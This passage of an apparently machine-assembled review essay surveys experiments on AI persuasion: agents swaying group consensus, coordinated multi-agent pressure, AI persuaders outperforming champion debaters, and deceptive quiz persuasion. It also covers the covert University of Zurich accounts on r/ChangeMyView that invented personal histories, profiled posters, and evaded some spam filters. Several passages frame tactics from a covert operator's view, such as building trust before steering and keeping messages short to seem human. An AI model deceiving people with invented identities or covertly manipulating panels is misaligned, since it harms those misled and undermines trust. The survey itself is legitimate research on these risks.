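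But agents with a third of the seats had less influence on ideas than on words. The researchers also grouped the descriptions by meaning and calculated a similar score for these groups. The reported ratio between the two scores implies that the agents scored about 36 percent for ideas, well below an equal contribution per head. Agents with three quarters of the seats scored 100 percent for ideas.

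### Agents that persist and agents that adapt

Chen and colleagues kept the agents' share at one third and ran two more groups with different instructions. When they told the agents to keep their own wording, final agreement fell by 9.6 percent, and the ratio of the agents' influence on ideas to their influence on words rose from 0.60 to 1.30. When they told the agents to imitate their partners, agreement did not change significantly and the ratio fell to 0.34. A smaller model from the same family also had less influence, which the researchers attribute to its failure to keep its descriptions consistent. The people in that group agreed with one another about as well as those in the group with eighteen agents.

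The ratio is hard to interpret because it also rises when agents contribute fewer words. Still, the results suggest that stubborn agents can pull a group's ideas towards their own but make agreement harder to reach, which organisers may notice. Making agreement harder is a drawback only if the operator wants the group to agree. In a Delphi study where a statement needs 75 percent support to pass, a divided panel would suit an operator who wants the statement to fail.

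The stubborn agents are most like the sockpuppets that answered 90 in every round in the earlier example of twenty experts. Those sockpuppets held a sixth of the seats. In Chen and colleagues' game, three agents among 21 people, an eighth of the group, mostly moved towards the people, but their goal was to match their partners. Nobody gave three agents in a group of that size a fixed description to defend, so the game does not show what a small, determined minority could do.

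### Three agents against one person

An operator with several accounts can also choose how those accounts appear to agree or disagree. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people from Britain and the United States into group chats with three GPT-4o agents. They studied how agreement among AI agents can bias a user's judgment, not whether agents can pass as people. Each person discussed one question of fact and one of values, and reported their opinion and confidence before and after each of four rounds of chat.

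For some participants, all three agents argued against their opinion throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two took the participant's side. For a third set, one agent disagreed at first, a second joined it in the third round, and the last joined in the fourth.

On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when they faced three opponents, and least when they faced one. Confidence rose quickly among people who faced three opponents and later among those who watched the agents change sides. By the end, the latter group was more confident than people who had faced a lone opponent throughout. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

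Lee and Lee attribute this to agreement among the agents, independent of what the agents argued. The design doesn't fully separate these effects, because people who faced three opponents also read more arguments against their opinion and fewer in its favour. The main comparison also counts any change of opinion, including a move further away from the agents.

Some participants did move away. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their original view. Some dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men" and saw the lone opponent as more independent. Others grew suspicious when agents changed sides without explanation. An operator who controls most of the voices can move people quickly on factual questions, but repetition can expose the campaign. One account that gives a reason others can check may be more persuasive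 than three that echo each other. Bolger and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since a two-thirds majority reversed few people's answers.

### What it costs to be taken for an AI

Players in Chen and colleagues' description game were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, except in the group with eighteen agents, where they were more willing. The players were asked whether each partner had been human only after the game, when they were shown some of their earlier exchanges. They may have attributed descriptions to an AI because they disliked them, so the result does not establish that suspecting an AI made them less willing to adopt its descriptions.

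Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, avoided that difficulty by assigning the labels themselves. Their 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. Every player was human, but some were labelled as AI on the other players' screens. Players could not see their own label, so it could affect them only through how the others treated them.

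In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 percent less per round than those labelled human. They joined slightly fewer deals, 83.5 percent against 88.2 percent, but most of the gap came from smaller payments in the deals they joined. When human-labelled players faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Godazgar and colleagues found little evidence that the penalty shrank when the instructions described the AI as acting on a person's behalf.

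A panelist might offer an AI less money but still accept its facts. If the penalty does extend to opinions, operators have a reason to hide their agents, and honest experts have a reason not to mention that they used one. False accusations would also do harm, because people mistaken for AI would lose influence. In Yan and colleagues' chats, more than a quarter of the judgments about human teammates wrongly identified them as AI. A panel whose members have to guess who is human could discount its own experts almost as often as the AI agents.

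### How far this carries to experts

Most of these participants were strangers who met once and had little to lose by trusting a teammate. Experts have advantages that the experiments did not allow for. They may know who works in their field, and they can ask questions that someone with real experience should find easy. A good model could probably answer many of these, but it would have more trouble with questions about a shared conference or a former colleague. But the experiments found no link between education and detection, so they give no reason to expect that general ability would help experts spot an AI teammate.

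Experts should also have firmer opinions, at least within their specialty. The description game has no true answer, and players earned money by matching their partners, so adopting the agents' words was a good strategy. By contrast, a forecaster who copies a false estimate will be shown wrong when the outcome becomes known. Knowledge seems to offer only partial protection, since Dalkey's steadiest panelists tended to be more accurate but Tolon's drifted despite knowing the mathematics. Delphi studies also tend to ask about matters on which even specialists are unsure, so their experts may resemble Lee and Lee's participants more than the word "expert" suggests.

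Other differences favour the intruder. In a Delphi study, an agent does not need to keep up a conversation, reply at a believable speed or handle unexpected questions, and it can take as long as it needs to write a few paragraphs. If the organisers edit those paragraphs before circulating them, they may also remove the stylistic traces that the classifier used to identify the agents. The organisers would still have the original text, so they would be better placed than the panelists to look for an AI.

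## AI persuaders against people, from crowd workers to champion debaters

An AI panelist that passes as a person must still give reasons that change other people's answers, but most of the agents in the group experiments had no answer to promote. Persuasion experiments give each persuader a position to argue for and measure how far the listener moves towards it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners from Prolific.

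### A contest over British policy

In three of the experiments, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the average change in stated agreement compared with this control group, in percentage points.

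The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific workers to professionals. One group was roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 people who competed in a three-week tournament. Another was made up of debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Both groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI. A later experiment added canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

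| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Skill and preparation helped, since the debaters moved listeners much further than the laypeople did. But the AI systems moved listeners about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

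A few people may have been as persuasive as the AI despite these averages. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated each human persuader's effect, and the largest was 9.9 points. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. When they removed this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

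Results from older studies are more mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found a negligible average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, with large variation between studies. It suggests persuasiveness may depend on the subject and on how interactive the exchange is. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models in long conversations, which may be why they found such a wide gap.

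### Taking away length and speed

The researchers then tried to close the gap by inviting 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after, with both leads calculated the same way.

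Shortening and slowing the AI's replies worked better. In the first experiment, debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. The researchers told the models to write about as much as a debater and delayed their replies by about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

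Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the handicap and about 12 with it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of claims predicted that effect better than the number of words did. This evidence is strong but indirect. Nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant, and the handicap changed length and speed together, so it does not show how much each mattered.

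Only part of this applies to a Delphi panel. Panelists read finished rationales, so an AI gains nothing by replying quickly. Human experts can also take their time and paste in prepared material, which the experiment's chat program prevented. AI's lead over people might therefore be smaller on a panel, even without a word limit.

A word limit should reduce the AI's advantage further. The handicapped AI still wrote about 350 words over a typical conversation, so a single 100-word rationale would be a tighter restriction than the experiment's. But the handicap only brought the AI down to the level of a coached champion debater, who was about twice as persuasive as a random layperson, and few honest panelists argue that well.

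Short messages would suit a covert operator anyway. Listeners rated the handicapped AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, though their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. The long, fast messages persuaded people most but seemed least human.

### Whether the claims have to be true

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2025, compared models and persuasion strategies in an experiment with British adults. According to Stafford in *Language models are persuasive*, the best strategy was to provide facts and evidence. It beat techniques from psychology such as moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values. Whatever strategy the models followed, people tended to move further in conversations that contained more information.

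The more persuasive models were also less accurate. But inaccuracy was not itself associated with greater persuasion, and telling the models to persuade people regardless of the truth did not make them more persuasive. The errors look like a side effect of whatever made those models more persuasive.

In the 2026 experiments, too, accuracy made little difference to listeners. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up, with a correlation of 0.05. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. An operator therefore does not need to lie, but would probably face little penalty for lying if the readers resembled these listeners.

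Stafford finds the *Science* results reassuring, arguing that language models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that people will stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. Whether they stop trusting them depends on whether they find out that they have been misled.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues tested both truthful and deceptive persuasion. Their 888 quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and future events. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion. The instructions warned quiz takers that their partner might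 be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

When arguing for the right answer, Claude succeeded 88.6 percent of the time and people 85.1 percent, a lead of 3.5 points. When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude succeeded 45.7 percent of the time and people 35.4 percent, a lead of 10.3 points. People arguing for the right answer already succeeded so often that Claude had little room to do better, so its larger lead on wrong answers may not reflect a special talent for deception.

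These percentages also include people who would have chosen the same answer unaided. Comparing accuracy with that of the solo quiz takers, who got 70.2 percent right, avoids that problem. Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy to 82.4 percent, and its deceptive ones lowered it to 55.1 percent. The corresponding figures for human persuaders were 78.0 and 62.4 percent.

The advantage depended on the model. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the types of question that both had faced. DeepSeek had no significant lead overall or when truthful, but it led by 6.5 points when deceptive. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because quiz takers were not randomly assigned to the two experiments.

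Claude's lead also faded. It started about 13 points above the human persuaders and lost roughly one point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 percent sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude on 60.5 percent of questions, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Human persuaders saw no similar drop. People who knew enough to recognize that Claude was wrong once seem to have been more careful with it afterwards.

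### When nobody reveals the right answer

People who can't recognise an AI's mistakes may never learn to be careful with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues gave students two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer to a question they had not been confident about.

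In one experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The AI that had been right every time persuaded them in 95 percent of the final conversations, and the AI that had been wrong every time did so in 61 percent. In another experiment, students never saw the correct answers, and the AIs persuaded them in 90 and 89 percent, respectively.

Students in those experiments were easy to sway on the final question because they were unsure of their answers. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment with 420 students, in which the last question was the one each student had most confidently answered correctly. On that question, the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong on every earlier question persuaded 48 percent of students and one that had been right on every earlier question persuaded 38 percent, a difference that could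 easily be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 21 and 67 percent.

Most Delphi studies are closer to the version without feedback, because they ask questions that nobody can settle before the final round. A false panelist could therefore be wrong repeatedly without losing credibility. Forecasting platforms eventually score their members, but on long-range questions the scores may come years too late. Specialists have a safeguard that the students mostly lacked, because they already know some of the answers. A blunder within their own specialty would put them on guard, much as it did Liu and colleagues' quiz takers.

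The third experiment also tested how much the conversation contributed. Some students saw only a message from an AI assistant that named an answer and gave no reasons. That message persuaded 17 percent of them, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation. A written rationale lies between the two, because it gives reasons but cannot respond to objections.

### Short written reasons

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested written arguments, which are much more like the feedback in a Delphi study. The researchers took 100 everyday questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, from two tests of common sense. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one short argument that it was plausible and another that it was implausible. Prolific workers rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for, the argument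 against, or both. The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ratings from other people who had seen no arguments.

Arguments against an answer had the larger effect, lowering the average rating by 0.94 points on one test and 0.76 on the other. For correct answers, the drop was more than a point on both tests. Arguments in favour raised ratings of incorrect answers by nearly half a point but lowered ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", readers wonder whether it is obvious.

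The earlier ratings came from different people, who may have been more generous. Comparing the two kinds of argument with each other avoids this problem. People who read the argument for an answer rated that answer on average 1.05 points higher on one test, and 0.77 points higher on the other, than people who read the argument against it. These differences are large on a five-point scale, especially on matters of common sense, where everyone has some expertise.

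When both arguments were presented together, correct answers still lost about 0.7 points and incorrect answers barely changed. If experts on panels that circulate reasons from both sides respond in the same way, a false panelist could weaken support for a sound statement even when honest colleagues defend it. It would then be easier to block a sound statement than to get a bad one accepted.

An argument's length had almost no relation to how far ratings moved. This need not conflict with the finding that more claims persuade more. All of these arguments were short, and they mostly pointed out circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms. A good objection can fit in a sentence, so a word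 limit would not keep it out.

Raters in the experiment saw the argument before giving their only rating, whereas Delphi panelists have already committed to an answer and may be more reluctant to change it. The experiment also had no human-written arguments, so it does not show that GPT-4o was better at this than a person would have been.

### Changing opinions and prompting action

Most of these experiments measured opinions people stated in questionnaire ratings, but public consultations and prediction markets depend on what people do.

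*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some participants talked to AI models that tried to persuade them to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the first experiment, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had a neutral chat. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

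The AI's effect on opinions was only weakly correlated with its effect on signatures across the versions tested. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few combinations and strategies, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation, but the results for individual strategies also suggest that the two effects are not closely linked. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

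Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. An operator trying to fill a consultation with comments might therefore do better to mobilise sympathisers than to convert opponents. Experiments on opinions are a poor guide to how well mobilisation would work, but they remain relevant to Delphi panels.

AI can still have the advantage when the goal is to get people to act. In the last of the experiments against human persuaders, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, which is a different kind of information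 from arguments about policy.

Most of the change in opinion had worn off when the researchers contacted listeners from the policy experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The fading offers little protection to a Delphi study whose rounds are a few weeks apart, because the final ratings stand even if the panelists later return to their old opinions. Honest forecasters would have more time to recover on a question that stays open for a year.

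All of these participants were paid, and most would have had less reason to spend 14 minutes with a stranger outside a study. The covert accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView had to attract readers in a real forum.

### Whether expertise protects people

In the policy experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This is only weak evidence about experts, because the more knowledgeable listeners were still members of the public. The figures also don't measure how far knowledgeable people moved in total, only the difference between AI and human persuaders. And the questions were about what the government should do, which knowing the facts does not settle.

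Findings conflict on whether people who consider themselves more expert are harder to influence. In an exploratory analysis in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of decisions made with AI advice, people who considered themselves less expert were more easily influenced. Jones and colleagues found no protective effect of self-rated expertise among their participants, although people who were more confident of a particular answer were harder to talk out of it.

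Medical experiments have tested professionals for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

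Doctors given correct recommendations scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. Every doctor had access to some AI advice, so the gap combines the harm done by wrong recommendations with the loss of help from correct ones. A simulated study of 223 health professionals measured the harm separately. According to the summary in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below what the professionals achieved without any.

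Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

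In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, where participants saw the correct answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent of people in the final conversation if it had always been right before, and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. Human advisers were not significantly more persuasive when they had a good record. A covert participant could build trust in the same way, by giving sound answers to early questions and trying to steer people only on the one that matters.

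The doctors, however, knew or believed that the advice came from a machine, and may have deferred to it for that reason. A language model posing as a colleague would lose that authority. Being taken for an AI was a disadvantage in the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, but apparently not in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues. Participants in that experiment followed GPT-5 in 83 percent of conversations and human advisers in 65 percent, even though 94 percent of those who had talked to GPT-5 correctly identified it as an AI. On factual questions, an operator might therefore lose some influence by disguising a model as a person.

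Reasons can also help experts resist bad advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 points above the group without AI.

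When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who had seen its full reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time. The rate was 25 to 31 percent for those who had seen a single diagnosis with little explanation, and 63 to 80 percent for those who had seen the ranked list. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, and radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes alone. But a detailed explanation did not make the wrong answers noticeably more convincing than a brief one. GPT-4's reasoning was meant to reach the correct diagnosis, and it may have exposed the mistakes. A false panelist would choose the conclusion first and write the reasoning to defend it, as the AI did with Jones and colleagues' students.

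## The covert AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, to test AI persuasion. Unlike most laboratory participants, the people tested were not paid and did not know that a study was under way.

A member posts an opinion they accept may be flawed and invites others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge at least part of the opinion. If a comment leads the poster to change or reconsider their view, the poster awards it a delta, written ∆.

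### How the accounts worked

The researchers, who have kept their names private, described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract. A program skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

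For each post, the models wrote 16 replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content.

Many comments included invented personal histories. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. An account that argued against banning paid surrogacy claimed to have been a surrogate mother. The researchers' instructions to the profiling model also falsely stated that users had given informed consent. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret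 AI Experiment* reproduces that statement.

### The advantage over human commenters

The abstract covers comments on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded posts that had since been deleted, which left 478.

| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95 percent confidence interval | Share of regular commenters with a lower rate | Share of experts with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
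| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

The human figure covers direct replies to posts and counts a reply as successful if anyone earned a delta anywhere in the discussion beneath it, which is fairly generous. But it averages over all members, including those who put little effort into a reply. The last two columns partly address this by comparing the AI with individuals who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The "experts" among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

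Profiling the posters seems to have added little, since the difference between 18.0 and 16.8 percent could easily be due to chance. The model trained on successful comments did worst.

The size of the AI's advantage depends heavily on which comments are counted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7 percent. This is nearly three times the human rate but lower than the rate for the weakest condition in the abstract. If the three conditions were about the same size, the abstract's rates imply about 70 deltas from 478 comments. The other 1,305 comments would then have earned about 67 deltas, a rate of 5 percent.

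The larger total presumably includes comments on deleted posts, and perhaps some that no other user could see. Posters may be less likely to have awarded a delta in discussions they later deleted. The researchers did not report whether they also removed deleted posts from the human baseline, or whether they limited it to posts that needed no recent knowledge. If they did neither, the comparison could overstate how persuasive the AI was relative to humans.

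Willison (2025), in the blog post *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, raises a different objection. The planned instructions forbade the models to lie about facts and real events but allowed them to make up a persona and past experiences. Willison suggests that the results may show only that arguments backed by a convenient invented biography succeed more often than truthful ones, whether a person or a model writes them. The experiment therefore cannot separate the models' skill from the advantage of lying, though this matters less to an operator, who would have no reason to give up the invented biography.

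A delta is also a weak measure of lasting belief. Posters award it in public during a discussion, and the researchers did not ask them later what they thought. Posters can award the same delta for a small concession or a complete reversal. In one example the researchers reproduce, a poster who wants higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects awards one delta to a comment that raised factors the poster had ignored, and another to the argument that all teachers should earn more. Neither delta shows that the poster gave up the original proposal. In the laboratory, most of the opinion change that AI produced wore off within months, and nobody knows whether the posters' changes lasted longer.

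The team decided not to publish the study, so the abstract remains the main account of its results. The researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running, and no journal peer-reviewed it. Outsiders cannot recalculate the rates for each condition because the released comments are not labeled by condition or model. An AI advantage is plausible because it agrees with much of the laboratory evidence, but the figure of "three to six times" the human rate is preliminary, and nobody has been able to check it.

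### What users and filters noticed

According to the researchers, forum users never raised concerns during the experiment that AI might have written the comments. But the researchers also said that 21 of their original 34 accounts were shadowbanned within two weeks, as Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A shadowbanned account can still read the forum, but other users cannot see its posts.

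These two facts are compatible because users and filters had different evidence. Users mostly read one comment at a time, while Reddit's automated filters could examine how an account behaved. Slashdot lists the speed at which an account writes or posts among the signals that Reddit used in 2026. The filters may have caught new accounts that behaved like spammers, so the bans do not show that they recognised AI-written text.

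The filters stopped more than three fifths of the accounts before they could reach many people. The other 13 stayed active for months. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* notes that it is still unclear why the filters didn't stop them. Their low output may have helped. They posted about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that averages 7,000. The overall total suggests that this was their combined rate, or about one comment per account per day.

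The forum's rules seem to discourage public accusations, which makes the users' silence weaker evidence that nobody suspected the accounts. When the moderators announced the experiment, they reassured members that discussing the fake accounts would not break Rule 3. A suspicious member might have kept quiet or withheld a delta, but neither would have protected other readers. The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after it had ended.

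### What the comments contained

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them, which came from 33 accounts and had a median length of 226 words. They used Meta's language model Llama 3.3 to label each comment.

| Feature of the comment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any reference to identity, the writer's or someone else's | 1,030 | 67.2% |
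| Refers to someone else's identity | 707 | 46.1% |
| Claims an identity for the writer | 657 | 42.9% |
| Cites outside sources as authority | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Cites personal experience as authority | 991 | 64.7% |
| Cites formal credentials as authority | 59 | 3.9% |
| Disagrees, corrects or reframes | 1,429 | 93.3% |
| Concedes a point or partly agrees | 1,112 | 72.6% |
| Uses a vivid case as evidence that something is common | 671 | 43.8% |
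| Judges likelihood by a stereotype or a good story | 620 | 40.5% |
| Replaces a hard question with an easier one | 619 | 40.4% |

At least 1,009 comments must have both agreed and disagreed with the poster, so the accounts usually conceded something while arguing against the post. The high rate of disagreement is less surprising, because the forum requires direct replies to challenge the post.

The accounts cited personal experience about 17 times as often as formal credentials. They had no experience to draw on, so any first-person story was invented. An anecdote is much harder to check than a law degree or a medical licence, so the organisers of an expert panel could verify a member's qualifications and still have no easy way to verify a story about what that member saw at work.

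Some of the labels are applied loosely. Jaidka and Ahmed define identity targeting as a reference to the characteristics of the person addressed, but one of their examples is a comment that mentions teenagers in general. The count of 707 therefore probably overstates how often the accounts targeted the person they were addressing. Jaidka and Ahmed also describe confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, as especially prevalent, but the model found it in 374 comments and found four other patterns of faulty reasoning more often. Two people who checked a sample of the bias labels agreed with about 95 percent of them, though the researchers had used the same sample to improve the labelling.

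Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the accounts with human commenters from earlier studies of the forum. In those studies, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. The human comments came from different discussions, so some of the difference could reflect the topics. The analysis also leaves out which comments earned deltas, so it cannot show which tactics worked.

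### The dispute over the experiment

The CMV Mod Team published its objections on 26 April 2025 in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They objected to the false identities and to the profiling of people without their consent. They also said the researchers had switched, without consulting the ethics commission again, from the "values based arguments" it had authorised to personalised ones.

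The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. They argued that experiments with informed consent cannot show how people respond when they don't know that someone is trying to persuade them, as would be the case with a malicious operator. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. That method would not have answered the team's question, because a downloaded copy cannot show how an unsuspecting poster reacts to an AI's comment. But the moderators mainly argued that even a well-designed study would have been unethical if conducted this way.

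Other critics were concerned about the forum itself. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Exposing a covert campaign can therefore itself do some damage by making members doubt one another.

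The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before experiments. At first it also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Within days of the public announcement, it said the researchers had chosen not to publish.

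### Reddit's response

Reddit banned the remaining accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. In May 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would use outside services to check whether users were human. *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify* (Gülen, 2025) connects this plan with the Zurich experiment. Huffman also cited new regulatory requirements in a statement quoted by Social Media Today.

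Under the policy that followed in March 2026, only accounts with suspicious behaviour have to show that a person is behind them, for example with a passkey, a login method that requires a physical action on a device. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) also describes a label for permitted bots and better tools for reporting suspected ones. Reddit does not ban AI-written text, and each community can set its own rules on it. In July 2026 Reddit added spam detection based on language models, which it said prevented an average of 23 million views of spam a day, according to PCWPlus' *A Reddit mesterséges intelligenciával veszi fel a harcot… a mesterséges intelligencia ellen* (2026).

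These measures would not necessarily have stopped the Zurich team. Its accounts were only partly automated, and a researcher could have completed the passkey check whenever Reddit challenged an account. A passkey also does not prove that each account belongs to a different person. Reddit is considering services that could, such as World ID, which can use biometric data to confirm that a user is a unique person without revealing their name. Such services would still not show whether that person wrote the comments.

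### How the forum differs from an expert panel

People who post on r/ChangeMyView ask others to challenge their opinions, and they can award a delta to anyone who changes their mind. Experts join a panel to give their own judgment, and some will be reluctant to revise it in front of the organisers. The delta rates may therefore overstate how often a covert participant could change an expert's answer. They could also understate it, because a Reddit account has to compete with other commenters for the poster's attention, while Delphi organisers may circulate an outlier's reasons to the whole panel.

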